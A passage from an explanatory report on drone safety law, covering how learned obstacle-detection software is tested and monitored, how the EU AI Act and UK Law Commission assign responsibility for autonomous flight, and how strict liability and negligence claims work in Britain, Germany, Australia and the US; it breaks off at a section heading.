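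The amount of test data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. With five cable thicknesses, five distances, five backgrounds, four kinds of light and four kinds of weather, the domain has 2,000 combinations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than one cable in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Testing every combination this way would take six million encounters. In practice, developers have to combine similar conditions and argue that success in one is good evidence for another.

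The encounters used for testing need to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same cable on the same afternoon, they amount to roughly one encounter. Test images from the same flights as the training images aren't independent either, and they are misleading because the network may have learned to recognize the street instead of the cable.

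EASA's method would catch many of the mistakes that cause a network to fail in service, such as a training set with no winter pictures. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the list of conditions. If nobody thought to include a cable with Christmas lights on it, more data about the listed conditions would not reveal the gap.

Another problem is that the guidance may not cover highly autonomous drones. EASA sorts AI into three levels according to how much authority the human keeps. Level 1 assists a person and level 2 works together with one. At level 3 the system decides and acts largely by itself, and a person can step in only when it raises an alert, or not at all. The 2024 guidance and the 2025 proposal deal with levels 1 and 2. A delivery drone that swerves around a cable while one employee watches a dozen aircraft looks much more like level 3. Detailed rules may therefore come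 last for the software that matters most to people under a delivery route.

### What detection tests measure

Wires are much harder to detect than most other obstacles. In the earlier example, a one-centimetre cable 40 metres away was less than a pixel wide in the camera's image. At the same distance, a ten-centimetre steel member in a pylon or crane is about six pixels wide, and a person half a metre across is about 32.

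Madaan, Maturana and Scherer of Carnegie Mellon University published one of the better-known tests of wire detection in 2017. Accurately labelled pictures of real wires were scarce, so they first trained their networks on 67,000 images from flight videos with artificial wires drawn on. They then refined the networks on real photographs and tested them on others they had held back. Their best networks reached an average precision of 0.73 out of 1, a score that falls when a network misses parts of wires or marks things that are not wires. On a small computer suitable for a drone, the networks processed just over three images a second, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel more than six metres between images.

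Hardware and networks have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what a drone can do in 2026. The researchers' measure of success is still common, but it scores pixels in separate pictures, whereas a regulator needs to know how often the drone fails to detect a cable in time to stop. A network could miss half of a cable's pixels in every frame and still find the cable in time, or score well overall and miss every cable seen against trees. Measuring how often detection comes too late requires flights towards real cables at operating speed.

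Lattice structures, such as a crane's boom, cause a different problem because they are mostly empty space. A distance sensor may record the building behind the boom, and software that averages neighbouring readings can erase the thin bars. People are large enough to detect, but from directly overhead only their heads and shoulders are visible, and an umbrella or a tree may hide even those. A network trained on street-level photographs would have had few examples of that view.

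Regulators have a suitable measure for collisions with crewed aircraft. SORA's "risk ratio" is the chance of a collision with the detect and avoid system divided by the chance without it. The ratio may be at most 0.66 in ARC-b, 0.33 in ARC-c and 0.1 in ARC-d. ARC-b is the quietest of these airspaces, so an acceptable system there could leave two-thirds of the original risk. SORA has no equivalent ratio for cables, even though a drone that descends into gardens all day will meet far more cables than it will helicopters.

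### A simple monitor that can take over

Another way to approve a complex program is to stop relying on it for safety. Engineers add a much simpler program, the monitor, which checks whether the drone is within safe limits and, if it is not, switches control to an equally simple recovery action. ASTM standard F3269 describes this arrangement, known as run-time assurance. The monitor and the recovery action must meet the strict software requirements, which allows the complex program to meet looser ones.

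Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a cable. Its network uses a camera to recognise obstacles and plan a route. The monitor uses a separate radar that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, without trying to identify it. The drone can slow by 5 metres per second every second, the brakes take half a second to respond, and the designers want 5 metres to spare. At speed v, the monitor therefore needs this much clear distance in metres:

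d = 0.5v + v²/10 + 5

At 20 metres per second that is 10 + 40 + 5, or 55 metres. The monitor repeats the calculation ten times a second.

The low sun blinds the camera, and the network plans a route straight through the cable. The radar first detects the cable at 60 metres, but the monitor takes control and brakes only when the distance falls to 55 metres, a quarter of a second later. The drone travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and another 40 while it slows down, so it stops about 5 metres from the cable. The monitor may react up to a tenth of a second late, which could reduce that gap to about 3 metres. After stopping, the drone hovers, backs away along the path it has just flown and alerts the remote pilot.

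A reviewer can check this monitor in the conventional way because it has only one requirement, one formula and a few lines of code. A computer could test it in seconds, using about 200,000 calculations to cover every speed up to 20 metres per second and every distance up to 100 metres in steps of a tenth.

The radar is the weak point, because if it cannot detect the cable until the drone is 35 metres away, the monitor will brake at once but the drone will still hit the cable at about 12 metres per second. The monitor therefore also has to keep the drone slow enough to stop within the distance at which the radar reliably detects cables.

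| Reliable detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 55 m | 20 m/s |
| 35 m | 15 m/s |
| 20 m | 10 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m/s |

Someone still has to measure that distance for thin cables, at various angles and in rain. Radar reflects much better from a cable at a right angle to its beam than from a slanted one. The monitor makes the assessment far easier, because testers have to examine one sensor rather than millions of neural network weights.

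The camera and the radar should also fail for different reasons. If each misses one cable in 100 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in 10,000. If both tend to miss the same very thin cables, that rate could be close to one in 100. A monitor that used the same camera as the network would add little protection.

Operators will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive if it often raises false alarms. If it brakes for a bird or a patch of rain once every 100 kilometres, a depot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day, each a ten-kilometre round trip, will have 100 unnecessary stops a day. An approval should therefore lock the monitor's settings as well as its code.

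A monitor also can't cover everything. Hovering is a safe response for a multi-rotor drone, but a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air and would have to turn or climb. Some tasks have no simple check. For example, a drone must not release a parcel while a child is standing below, but a radar that measures only distance can't tell a child from a garden chair. The cautious answer is to hold the parcel whenever anything unexpected is below, although some deliveries will then fail.

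### How the EU AI Act treats drones

Article 2(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts products covered by certain transport laws from most of the Act. These laws include the EU's basic aviation regulation, as far as it deals with drones and their parts. Without this exemption, an obstacle-avoidance network on a drone that needs outside approval would seem to face the Act's heaviest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI safety components of certain regulated products.

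Only a few provisions of the AI Act then apply. Article 6(1) determines which systems count as high-risk, Articles 102 to 109 amend the transport laws, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act. None of these imposes obligations on drone manufacturers. Article 108 matters most for drones because it requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They therefore influence drone rules indirectly, and EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to supply the technical detail.

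This division of labour is sensible, since EASA knows how aircraft fail and a second approval under a general AI law would mostly duplicate its work. But until the aviation rules take effect, a high-risk drone system is exempt from the Act's detailed duties and not yet subject to equivalent ones.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, change little for drones. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI in products until August 2028. Those duties do not apply directly to drones, so the postponement gives drone manufacturers no extra time. The Act can still apply to other software that an operator uses, such as a program that identifies people in the drone's video. That program is not part of the aircraft's safety equipment, so aviation law does not exempt it from the Act.

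### The Law Commission's recommendations

The Law Commission considers Britain's existing certification framework sufficient for less advanced AI, because the Civil Aviation Authority can adjust the specifications and guidance as needed. The framework may need to be reconsidered for more advanced AI, but the Commission does not expect such systems to be approved for at least a decade and thinks it is too early to recommend anything.

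That timetable is plausible for aircraft that carry passengers with no pilot able to intervene, but less so for parcel drones, whose software may have to avoid a cable before any supervisor could react. Such a drone can often fly in the specific category without an aircraft certificate. The CAA could therefore face the hard questions about learned software in an ordinary application to fly, long before anyone asks it to certify an advanced system.

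For fully autonomous operations in the specific category, the Commission did recommend new rules. At present the operator must allocate duties that would otherwise fall to the remote pilot, but without a pilot it is hard to say who should receive them. Recommendation 25 would instead require the operator to use a drone that can:

- comply with the limits and conditions of its authorisation;
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and end a flight that may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property;
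- obey the restrictions in geographical zones;
- follow the operator's procedures; and
- stay away from emergency responses unless the emergency services have given permission.

The recommendation turns a pilot's duties into a specification for a machine, which is the right approach when nobody can intervene. But some of the wording is hard to test. A human pilot can read "avoid any risk of collision" as an instruction to take great care, whereas no detect and avoid system reduces the risk to zero, so the CAA would have to turn the phrase into a number, as SORA does with its risk ratios. It would also need to say how a drone would receive the information that firefighters have just arrived at a house on its route, which depends on somebody sending it in time.

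The legal duty would fall on the operator, although only the manufacturer and the software developer can build these abilities into the drone. An operator would presumably rely on their evidence and require it in the purchase contract. Product liability law determines whether an approval protects the manufacturer if someone later sues.

Recommendation 26 would make flight data recorders mandatory for autonomous drone operations. The Commission argues that recordings help the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates crashes in the UK, to prevent further accidents. The summary of the Commission's report does not specify what the recorder should store. Speed, height and position would show that a drone flew into a cable, but to find out why, investigators would also need the last seconds of camera and radar data, the network's output, when any monitor took over, and the exact software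 version on board.

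## Who answers to the regulator when no pilot is flying

Even after approving a drone, a regulator needs a person or company to hold to account when a flight breaks the rules. In crewed aviation, that is mainly the pilot-in-command, whom a treaty quoted by the Law Commission describes as "in command and charged with the safe conduct of the flight". As software takes over the flying, lawmakers can treat whoever is watching as the pilot or move the pilot's duties to the company. Britain and the EU treat the person watching as the pilot until nobody is able to intervene. The United States proposes moving the duties to the company well before that point.

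### One pilot for each drone

Part 107 makes one person, the remote pilot in command, responsible for almost everything. The pilot must check the drone and the site before take-off, ensure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control, and comply with every other rule that applies to the flight. The pilot has the final say on whether to fly, even if an employer bought the drone and set the schedule.

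European and British law divides duties between the operator and the remote pilot. In the specific category, the operator writes the procedures, designates a remote pilot for each flight, makes sure the crew is competent, maintains the drone and keeps the records. The remote pilot must be fit to fly, check the drone and the area beforehand, stay within the authorisation, avoid crewed aircraft, and break off the flight if it endangers people or property. In the bridge inspection described earlier, the firm would be in breach if it maintained the drone poorly, and the technician would be in breach if they kept flying after a walker got past the barrier.

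A remote pilot must be a human, but the operator can be a company. The Air Navigation Order 2016, Britain's main set of domestic flying rules, defines the operator as whoever has "the management" of the aircraft at the time. Leasing can make it hard to tell who that is. According to the Law Commission, an airliner leased with its crew flies under its owner's certificate, and one leased without a crew flies under the hirer's. If drone delivery follows the same pattern, a supermarket that hires a delivery firm's drones and staff will not become the operator, but one that leases only the drones and supplies its own staff probably will.

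Many older British rules refer to a "pilot" or an "operator". The Law Commission recommends that these words should include remote pilots and drone operators wherever the rules apply to drones, so that nobody escapes a duty because of the wording. It also recommends giving the remote pilot of a commercial air transport flight the responsibilities of an airliner's commander. The Commission was thinking mainly of passengers, but commercial air transport includes cargo carried for payment, so the change could affect parcel drones in the certified category.

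Even a pilot with only one drone does not control its every movement. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher quoted by the Law Commission, points out that a drone that needed constant steering could not survive an interruption of its radio link. Most pilots are therefore already supervisors. When the link fails and the drone flies itself home, the flight still legally has a remote pilot, who can do nothing until the link returns. The regulator can fairly examine only what the pilot did beforehand, such as checking the return route for cranes.

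### One person watching many drones

Under Part 107, a person needs a waiver to act as pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. British law has no such ban outside the open category, but the Law Commission found that, without an explicit rule, it is unclear whether one person can legally be the pilot of several aircraft at once. If the CAA and the Department for Transport decide to allow such flights, the Commission wants the regulations to confirm that one person can be the pilot of more than one aircraft.

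The next decision is how many drones one person may watch. According to the final report, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, more of those consulted wanted an upper limit than did not, but most of those who wanted one did not ask for a fixed number. The Commission rejected a fixed limit in legislation because it could be arbitrary and hold back new kinds of operation. Instead, the CAA would set a limit in each operator's authorisation and publish guidance once it has more experience.

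A rough calculation supports the Commission by showing that a fixed number of drones per supervisor would be too high for some operators and too low for others. Suppose each drone needs help at random about once every 30 minutes, and each problem takes 30 seconds to resolve. Someone watching 12 drones would spend a fifth of their time on problems, and in about one case in six, a second drone would need help before the first problem was resolved. With 40 drones, this would happen nearly half the time. If better software reduced the requests to one every five hours per drone, it would happen in only about one case in 16 with 40 drones, making the larger fleet easier to supervise than the original 12.

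The calculation assumes that the problems are unrelated. If satellite navigation failed across a town, all 12 drones could need help at once, and the last would wait five and a half minutes. Unless it could hold its position or land by itself, it would travel 6.6 kilometres in that time at 20 metres per second. Before the CAA accepts a ratio, it should ask what the fleet does when nobody is free to help.

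The software company D-RisQ made a related argument in its response to the Law Commission's consultation on traffic management. It said an autonomous aircraft's safety has to come from onboard equipment working in real time, because ground systems will eventually lose power. It added that if safety depended on the ground system, it would be hard to decide who was at fault after an accident.

### The company in place of the pilot under Part 108

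Under Part 108, as proposed in August 2025, the company that holds the permit or certificate would answer for the flight instead of a pilot in command. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the safety and security of all its flights and make sure that staff were trained. Flight coordinators would replace the pilots and work under the supervisor. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot certificate, but they would all have to pass a federal security check. The company would decide what training they needed.

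Suppose a coordinator is dealing with one drone and fails to notice another drifting towards a motorway. Under Part 107, an FAA investigator would start with what the pilot did wrong. Under Part 108, the investigator could start by asking why the company gave one coordinator so many drones, why its software did not stop the drift, and whether the supervisor knew of earlier incidents. Starting with the company is better because it chose the software and the number of staff.

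The proposal also has drawbacks. A supervisor responsible for several depots cannot know much about any particular flight, so there may be no individual who takes the company's duty seriously. The FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate, which may deter someone who flies for a living more than a fine would, but a coordinator would have no certificate to suspend.

### Why the Law Commission would keep the remote pilot

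Britain would still treat the coordinator as a remote pilot. The Law Commission gave two further reasons for not creating a separate "flight supervisor" now. It considered the existing role sufficient, and it thought it impossible at this early stage to define the new one for every kind of flight.

Under this approach, a person watching many drones may be blamed for a crash they could not have prevented. In the earlier cable example, the radar detected the cable a quarter of a second before the drone had to start braking. No human could have reacted in time, even while watching only that drone. Yet the law defines the person at the screen as responsible for conducting the flight safely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

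A similar case happened on the road in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame was at least partly fair. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and for failing to supervise its drivers properly. A drone company that gives an employee more aircraft than anyone could watch deserves the same criticism.

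The Commission's accountability argument addresses the risk that nobody will be accountable, but not the risk of holding the wrong person accountable. A better reply is that a remote pilot does not breach a duty every time a drone crashes. A pilot who had no warning of the cable did not breach the duty to break off a dangerous flight.

Regulators can also choose not to punish honest mistakes. The CAA told the Law Commission that it puts "Just Culture" ahead of enforcement where appropriate. Under this approach, staff can report their errors without fear of punishment unless they were grossly negligent or broke the rules deliberately. The CAA added that Just Culture will need more thought as automation changes people's roles and responsibilities.

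But Just Culture is a policy and gives the pilot no right to rely on it in court. British road law will go further. Once the main parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car will be immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives while it is driving itself. The Commission's summary proposes no such immunity for remote pilots. A remote pilot should at least not be in breach if the operator's staffing or equipment left them no realistic chance to intervene. This narrower rule would remove most of the unfairness without creating a new role.

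### Switching between piloted and autonomous flight

A drone might one day fly autonomously over farmland and switch to a remote pilot's control as it approaches a town. The UK regulation does not address such a switch, and the Law Commission found that the industry and its regulators had hardly discussed it. The Commission did not recommend allowing switches in general, because there was too little evidence about how to make them safe and the human factors were outside its expertise. If the government allows them, the Commission wants the rules to set the conditions for a switch and to state who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

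Responsibility is hardest to assign while control is passing from the drone to a pilot. Suppose the drone runs into fog at 20 metres per second and alerts a pilot, who needs 15 seconds to understand where it is and what is nearby. The drone travels 300 metres in that time. If responsibility passes to the pilot with the alert, the pilot answers for 300 metres of flight they could not influence. If it passes only when the pilot accepts control, the operator answers for those 300 metres, and the drone must be able to land or hold safely if nobody accepts.

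The second rule is fairer and probably safer, since it gives operators a reason to buy drones that do not need a pilot to take over quickly. It would work only if the drone recorded when a pilot accepted control. It should also hold a pilot who accepts a drone already in trouble responsible only for what they do next.

### When nobody can intervene

When no remote pilot can intervene, the operator must reassign the pilot's tasks for every phase of the flight. For the specific category, the regulation emphasises the checks before take-off and the duties during the flight.

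The preflight checks are easy to reassign: a depot worker can inspect the propellers and a computer can look up current airspace restrictions, while the operator remains legally responsible for ensuring both are done. The Law Commission saw no need to change the law on these checks. To cover the duties in flight, the operator would have to use a drone that meets the specification in Recommendation 25. The table shows how the duties would move in Britain's specific category if the government accepted these recommendations.

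| Duty | One pilot, one drone | One pilot, many drones | Nobody able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures, maintenance and staff training | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Checks before take-off | Remote pilot | Remote pilot, probably relying on depot staff and software | Operator, through staff or software |
| Avoiding crewed aircraft and ending a dangerous flight | Remote pilot | Remote pilot, with software often acting first | Operator, by using a drone that can do this itself |
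| Responsibility during a switch | Not applicable | Not applicable | For new rules to settle, if the government allows switching |

The certified category has no operating rules for autonomous flight yet. The Commission considered giving the pilot's remaining duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a "flight supervisor". Unlike the supervisor it rejected for piloted flights, this one would have no power to intervene. They would be responsible for matters such as the checks before take-off and accident reports. The Commission thought it too early for a formal recommendation but broadly favoured the operator, which could delegate the practical work but remain legally responsible for the safety of the whole flight.

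This is sensible, but it makes responsibility depend heavily on whether someone can intervene. Suppose a company's employee watches 50 drones and can stop any of them with a button. The employee is the remote pilot and owes the duties in flight. If the company removes the button, those duties move to the company, even if the employee never had time to use it. A company could therefore keep a nearly useless button so that the employee answers to the regulator for those duties and the company avoids the requirements for autonomous flight. The CAA can prevent this by asking for evidence that the employee can use the button in time.

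### Fines and certificates in the United States

Since 2024, the FAA has been able to seek civil penalties of up to $75,000 per violation for unsafe or unauthorised drone flights. In August 2024, it announced proposed penalties totalling $341,413 against 27 drone operators, an average of about $12,600 each.

Companies can face much larger penalties because each flight can count as a separate violation. In 2015 the FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against the aerial photography company SkyPan International for 65 flights above New York and Chicago. The company settled for $200,000 in 2017. A delivery depot with a faulty map could make 65 unlawful flights in a morning. For 1,000 unlawful flights in a day, the theoretical maximum would be $75 million, though the SkyPan settlement suggests the FAA would accept far less.

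The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and the order is normally on hold until the appeal ends, unless the FAA declares an emergency. Losing its Part 135 certificate would be far worse for a delivery company than a fine because it would have to stop deliveries. For minor, unintentional violations, the FAA often prefers counselling or extra training. Under Part 108, it would act mainly against the company's permit or certificate.

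Federal law also makes it a crime to fly a drone in a way that knowingly or recklessly interferes with an occupied aircraft and puts the people on board in imminent danger. This offence doesn't cover a reckless flight that endangers only pedestrians, which would have to come under other laws.

### Article 265 and enforcement in Britain

In the EU, each member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In Britain, criminal liability for breaking aviation safety rules comes mainly from article 265 of the Air Navigation Order. When someone breaks a rule covered by the article in relation to an aircraft, the article treats the operator and the pilot in command as having broken it too, unless they prove that it happened without their consent or connivance and that they used all due diligence to prevent it. The accused also has a defence if they could not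 have avoided the cause by taking reasonable care.

Suppose a software update deletes a restricted zone from a delivery drone's map, and the drone flies through the zone. If article 265 applied, the operator would have to prove that it had tested the update thoroughly. The remote pilot would have to prove that they had supervised the flight diligently, but it is unclear how much attention each drone needs when one person is watching 12. The two defences are also inconsistent, because a pilot who took reasonable care, but not every possible precaution, might succeed with one and fail with the other.

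The Law Commission concluded that article 265 is needlessly complicated, that its defences are particularly unclear, and that its results are hard to explain or justify. It recommends reform guided by six factors set out in its full report. Its provisional view in 2024 was more favourable. According to the law firm Weightmans' summary, the Commission then thought that the Order should continue to place criminal liability on operators, and that the remote pilot should count as the pilot in command for the defence of reasonable care. The two positions are compatible, since Parliament could keep the operator liable and still rewrite the defences.

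The reform can matter even if the CAA continues to bring few prosecutions, as the Law Commission expects in its impact assessment, because the threat of prosecution can still affect behaviour. A remote pilot who does not know whether the law would treat a near miss as a crime has a reason not to report it, and the CAA needs those reports to judge how many drones one person can safely watch.

The Order also makes it an offence to endanger a person or property recklessly or negligently with an aircraft, which is the rule most relevant to people below a delivery route. The offence of hijacking does not cover a hacker who takes control of a drone, because a hijacker must be on board and use force or threats. The Law Commission would extend the offence to people who seize an aircraft remotely or by technological means.

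The Commission recommends a new offence for traffic management providers that use equipment the CAA has not approved, along with a range of smaller penalties. If the CAA could only withdraw a provider's certificate, it might ignore minor breaches, because withdrawal could cut off service to every drone that relied on the provider.

Even where an offence exists, it may be unclear who should enforce it. Respondents to the Commission's first consultation did not know which body was responsible for enforcing and prosecuting offences under the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, which gave the police new powers over drones. The police chiefs' council, the CAA and two government departments signed an agreement on drone misuse in 2014 and updated it in 2016, but it is no longer in force. The Commission recommends that they consider a new agreement or otherwise formalise their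 cooperation.

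## Claims against the operator

Suppose a falling delivery drone breaks a cyclist's collarbone. The obvious parties for her to sue are the company that flew the drone and the company that owned it. In Britain, Germany, Australia and a few American states, she can rely on strict liability. In most American states, she must prove that the operator was careless, which is harder when software was flying the drone.

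### Britain's rule for damage on the ground

Britain has made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground since 1920. The current rule, in the *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), covers loss or damage that an aircraft causes to people or property on land or water while it is flying, taking off or landing. It also covers damage from anything that falls from the aircraft, such as a parcel. The rule has no cap on damages and no minimum weight for the aircraft. The Law Commission thought in 2024 that the rule would work the same way with a remote pilot as with one on board.

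An operator can be liable even if the drone does not hit anyone. If a drone swoops low over a road and a startled driver steers into a barrier, the driver can argue that an aircraft in flight caused the damage, though he would still have to prove that the drone made him swerve. In *Glen v Korean Airlines* (2003), a case about people who saw a cargo plane crash near Stansted, the High Court held that this liability can also cover psychiatric illness.

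The owner is liable, whether or not it operated the drone. The Act does not define "owner", and the Law Commission suggests that it means someone with a general property interest in the aircraft. This is awkward for drone victims, because outside the certified category Britain registers operators, not individual drones. The number on the wreckage therefore identifies the operator, and the victim may have to press the operator for the owner's name. The Commission thinks updating the wording, which dates from 1920, may be desirable, but it considers this a problem for aviation law in general and outside its project.

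Liability moves from the owner to the hirer if the hire lasts more than 14 days and the owner employs none of the crew. If a supermarket leases ten drones for a year from a company whose software flies them without a crew, the supermarket would have to pay the cyclist, even though the leasing company may control every flight. In 2024 the Law Commission proposed that liability should move only if the lease also made the hirer responsible for operating the drone. Its 2026 recommendations do not include this change, so the supermarket should ask the leasing company to promise reimbursement. If the leasing company employs ground staff who handle the drones, the Commission would expect them to count as crew, which would leave the leasing company liable.

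The main uncertainty concerns victims who were partly to blame. The Act removes strict liability if the victim's own negligence "caused or contributed to" the loss, and the English courts have not decided whether this defeats the claim or only reduces it. If the cyclist lost £50,000 and was 20 per cent to blame because she was looking at her phone, she would receive £40,000 if the claim is reduced and nothing if it is defeated. The aviation law textbook *Shawcross and Beaumont* favours reduction, relying on an Australian judgment from 1987. She would be wise to claim in negligence as well, where her fault would only reduce her damages.

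### Germany's caps and Australia's shared liability

Germany's air traffic act, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, makes an aircraft's keeper strictly liable for death, injury and property damage from an accident in the aircraft's operation. The keeper is roughly the person who uses the aircraft at their own expense and controls its use, which for a delivery drone is normally the operator. Compensation includes pain and suffering and the grief of close relatives. If someone uses the drone without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper's own fault made the use possible, in which case both are liable. A company that never changed the default password on its control system could therefore have to pay for damage caused by a hacker who took over its drone.

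Under strict liability in Germany, the keeper of an aircraft under 500 kilograms pays at most 750,000 units of account per accident, or about $1 million. A unit of account is a Special Drawing Right (SDR), a basket of currencies that the International Monetary Fund maintains. Each injured person can receive at most €600,000 as a lump sum, or €36,000 a year. If the claims exceed the limit for the accident, each is reduced in proportion. Three people with losses of 400,000, 350,000 and 250,000 units would each receive 75 per cent of their losses, so the first would get 300,000 units. If there is also property damage, two-thirds of the money goes first to the injured.

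These caps were designed for small crewed aircraft as well as drones, so most drone victims' losses will fall below them. The caps don't limit other claims, so a victim with larger losses can sue in negligence for the rest. The notice deadline is a more common problem. A victim must notify the liable person within three months of learning of the damage and that person's identity, or lose the claim under the act, unless the delay was not the victim's fault or the keeper found out in time some other way.

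According to a bill in the Bundestag, German law distinguishes model aircraft, flown for sport or leisure, from unmanned aircraft systems, flown for other, especially commercial, purposes. The air traffic act treats both as aircraft, so hobbyists and delivery companies are both strictly liable, even for small drones.

Australia's *Damage by Aircraft Act 1999* lets the victim choose among several defendants. The operator and the owner are each liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can recover a fair share from the other. Someone who lends a drone for 14 days or less is also liable. An owner that only leases out or finances the drone and plays no active part in flying it is not liable. Damages are not capped, and since 2013 a victim's carelessness has only reduced them.

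The Australian rule covers fewer causes of harm than the British one. The harm must result from an impact with the aircraft, a piece of it or something that fell from it, or from the consequences of such an impact. If a drone hits a power line and starts a fire, the owner of a house that burns can claim. A driver who is hurt swerving to avoid a swooping drone probably cannot. A victim also cannot recover for mental injury alone. A father who watches a drone strike his daughter has no claim under the Act for his own trauma unless he also suffered other harm or his property was damaged.

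The Act excludes "model aircraft" without defining them. Australian aviation rules use that term for aircraft flown for sport or recreation, so the Act should cover a delivery drone but not a hobbyist's. The states have their own laws on the subject, and those of Queensland and South Australia closely mirror the federal Act, according to Mondaq's *Unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs or RPA) or drones*. Strict liability also does not help a victim who does not know whom to sue. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Drone safety is paramount and requires forward thinking Australian law* (2016) warned that owners and operators were very hard to identify after an accident, partly because hobbyists did not have to register. Delivery companies paint their names on their drones, so the problem mostly affects victims of hobbyists' drones.

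### Why few states joined the Rome Convention

The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*, signed in Rome in 1952, was an attempt to make these rules uniform for foreign aircraft. Its preamble states two conflicting aims, which are to ensure adequate compensation for people on the ground and to limit liability so as not to hinder international aviation. The operator is strictly liable, and the registered owner is presumed to be the operator unless the owner proves otherwise.

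The *Study of Legal Issues Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2015), prepared by the secretariat of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, concluded that the treaty clearly covers remotely piloted aircraft. The victim would gain little from this because the treaty caps compensation at a low level. The original limit for an aircraft of up to 1,000 kilograms was 500,000 gold francs per accident, which ICAO put at about $40,000. A 1978 protocol raised it to 300,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) for aircraft of up to 2,000 kilograms, with at most 125,000 SDRs for each person killed or injured.

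ICAO's list of parties to the convention had 51 entries in October 2022, and only 12 states had joined the protocol by 2015. According to ICAO, the usual explanation for the low numbers is that states thought the liability limits too low, but some also disliked the near-absolute liability, the rules on which courts could hear claims and the requirements for financial security. Mondaq's *The Rome Convention Re-visited* notes that Italy and Russia were the only G8 members to ratify, and infers that most governments preferred no limits. Britain's uncapped rule fits that explanation. Australia joined but later withdrew, and its 1999 Act could not take effect until the withdrawal did.

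Two replacement treaties of 2009 have also failed to attract enough support. By 2015 the one for ordinary accidents had seven of the 35 ratifications it needed. It also drops the presumption that the registered owner is the operator, because so many airlines now lease their aircraft, so the victim must prove who was operating. This would make a claim harder after a drone accident where one company owned the aircraft, a second ran the control centre and a third sold the deliveries.

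### The American states that kept strict liability

Many American states adopted strict liability in the 1920s, when aircraft crashed often. Most later repealed it, but Delaware kept it. Under the Delaware Code's *Damage on land; liability* (2023), the owner of every aircraft flown over the state is "absolutely liable" for harm to people and property below, "whether such owner was negligent or not". This covers harm from the aircraft's ascent, descent or flight and from falling objects. If the aircraft is leased, the victim can sue the owner, the lessee or both. A pilot who is neither the owner nor the lessee is liable only for their own negligence.

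The rule has no cap, but its defence is harsher on victims than Australia's. The rule doesn't cover an injury caused "in whole or in part" by the victim's negligence, so the cyclist who was 20 per cent to blame would have to prove the operator's negligence. The victim also gets a lien on the aircraft, meaning a right to have it sold to pay the claim. That may be worth having if the aircraft is a light plane, but a smashed drone would sell for almost nothing.

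Hawaii, Minnesota and New Jersey have similar statutes. In *Adler's Quality Bakery v. Gaseteria* (1960), which arose after a plane hit a television tower, New Jersey's highest court upheld the state's version and held that federal aviation law did not override it. However, under section 44112 of the federal transport code, a company that leases out an aircraft for at least 30 days is not liable for harm on the ground unless it has actual possession or operational control of the aircraft. A leasing company that also runs the flights by remote control would have difficulty claiming that protection.

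| Law | Who pays | If the victim was partly to blame | Limit for a small drone | Are small drones covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 76 | Owner, or a long-term hirer if the owner supplies no crew | Unsettled: less or nothing | None | Yes |
| Germany | Keeper | Damages fall | 750,000 SDRs per accident; €600,000 per person | Yes |
| Australia | Operator, owner and sometimes a short-term lender | Damages fall | None | Yes, except model aircraft |
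| Rome Convention, 1952 text | Operator | Damages fall | 500,000 gold francs | Yes, if foreign |
| Delaware | Owner and any lessee | No strict liability | None | "Every aircraft", with no minimum weight |

### A negligence claim from start to finish

If the cyclist's accident happens in Texas, she has to prove negligence, which means showing that the operator owed her a duty, breached it, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates.

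A claimant can easily establish that a company flying heavy drones over a street owes reasonable care to the people below. The company is also liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the claimant does not need to sue the pilot. In Britain too, the Law Commission expects few claims against pilots, since a pilot has less money than the company. If a shop hired an independent firm to make the delivery, the claim would normally be against that firm and not the shop.

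To prove a breach, someone injured by a falling drone might rely on a depot log in which a technician reported the forward camera as faulty an hour before take-off. The operator holds the log, and American courts can compel it to hand over such records only after the injured person has sued. They may also have to pay an engineer to interpret the records. If there is no log, they can ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, because drones don't ordinarily fall on people when their operators take care. Courts have allowed this inference since *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell on a passer-by. The inference is weaker when another company wrote the drone's software, because the operator can reply that that company may have been at fault.

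Her claim could fail on causation even with the log. If a working camera would also have missed such a thin cable, the failure to repair the camera made no difference. Her expert could test this by running the drone's software on pictures of the same cable from a working camera, if the operator kept the version the drone used that day.

Her damages would include medical bills, lost earnings and pain. A Texas court would reduce them by her share of the blame and award nothing if that share exceeded half. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, the traditional rule is that any contributory fault defeats a negligence claim. Under that rule, a cyclist in Virginia who glanced at her phone could recover nothing.

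### When the operator broke an FAA rule, and when it did not

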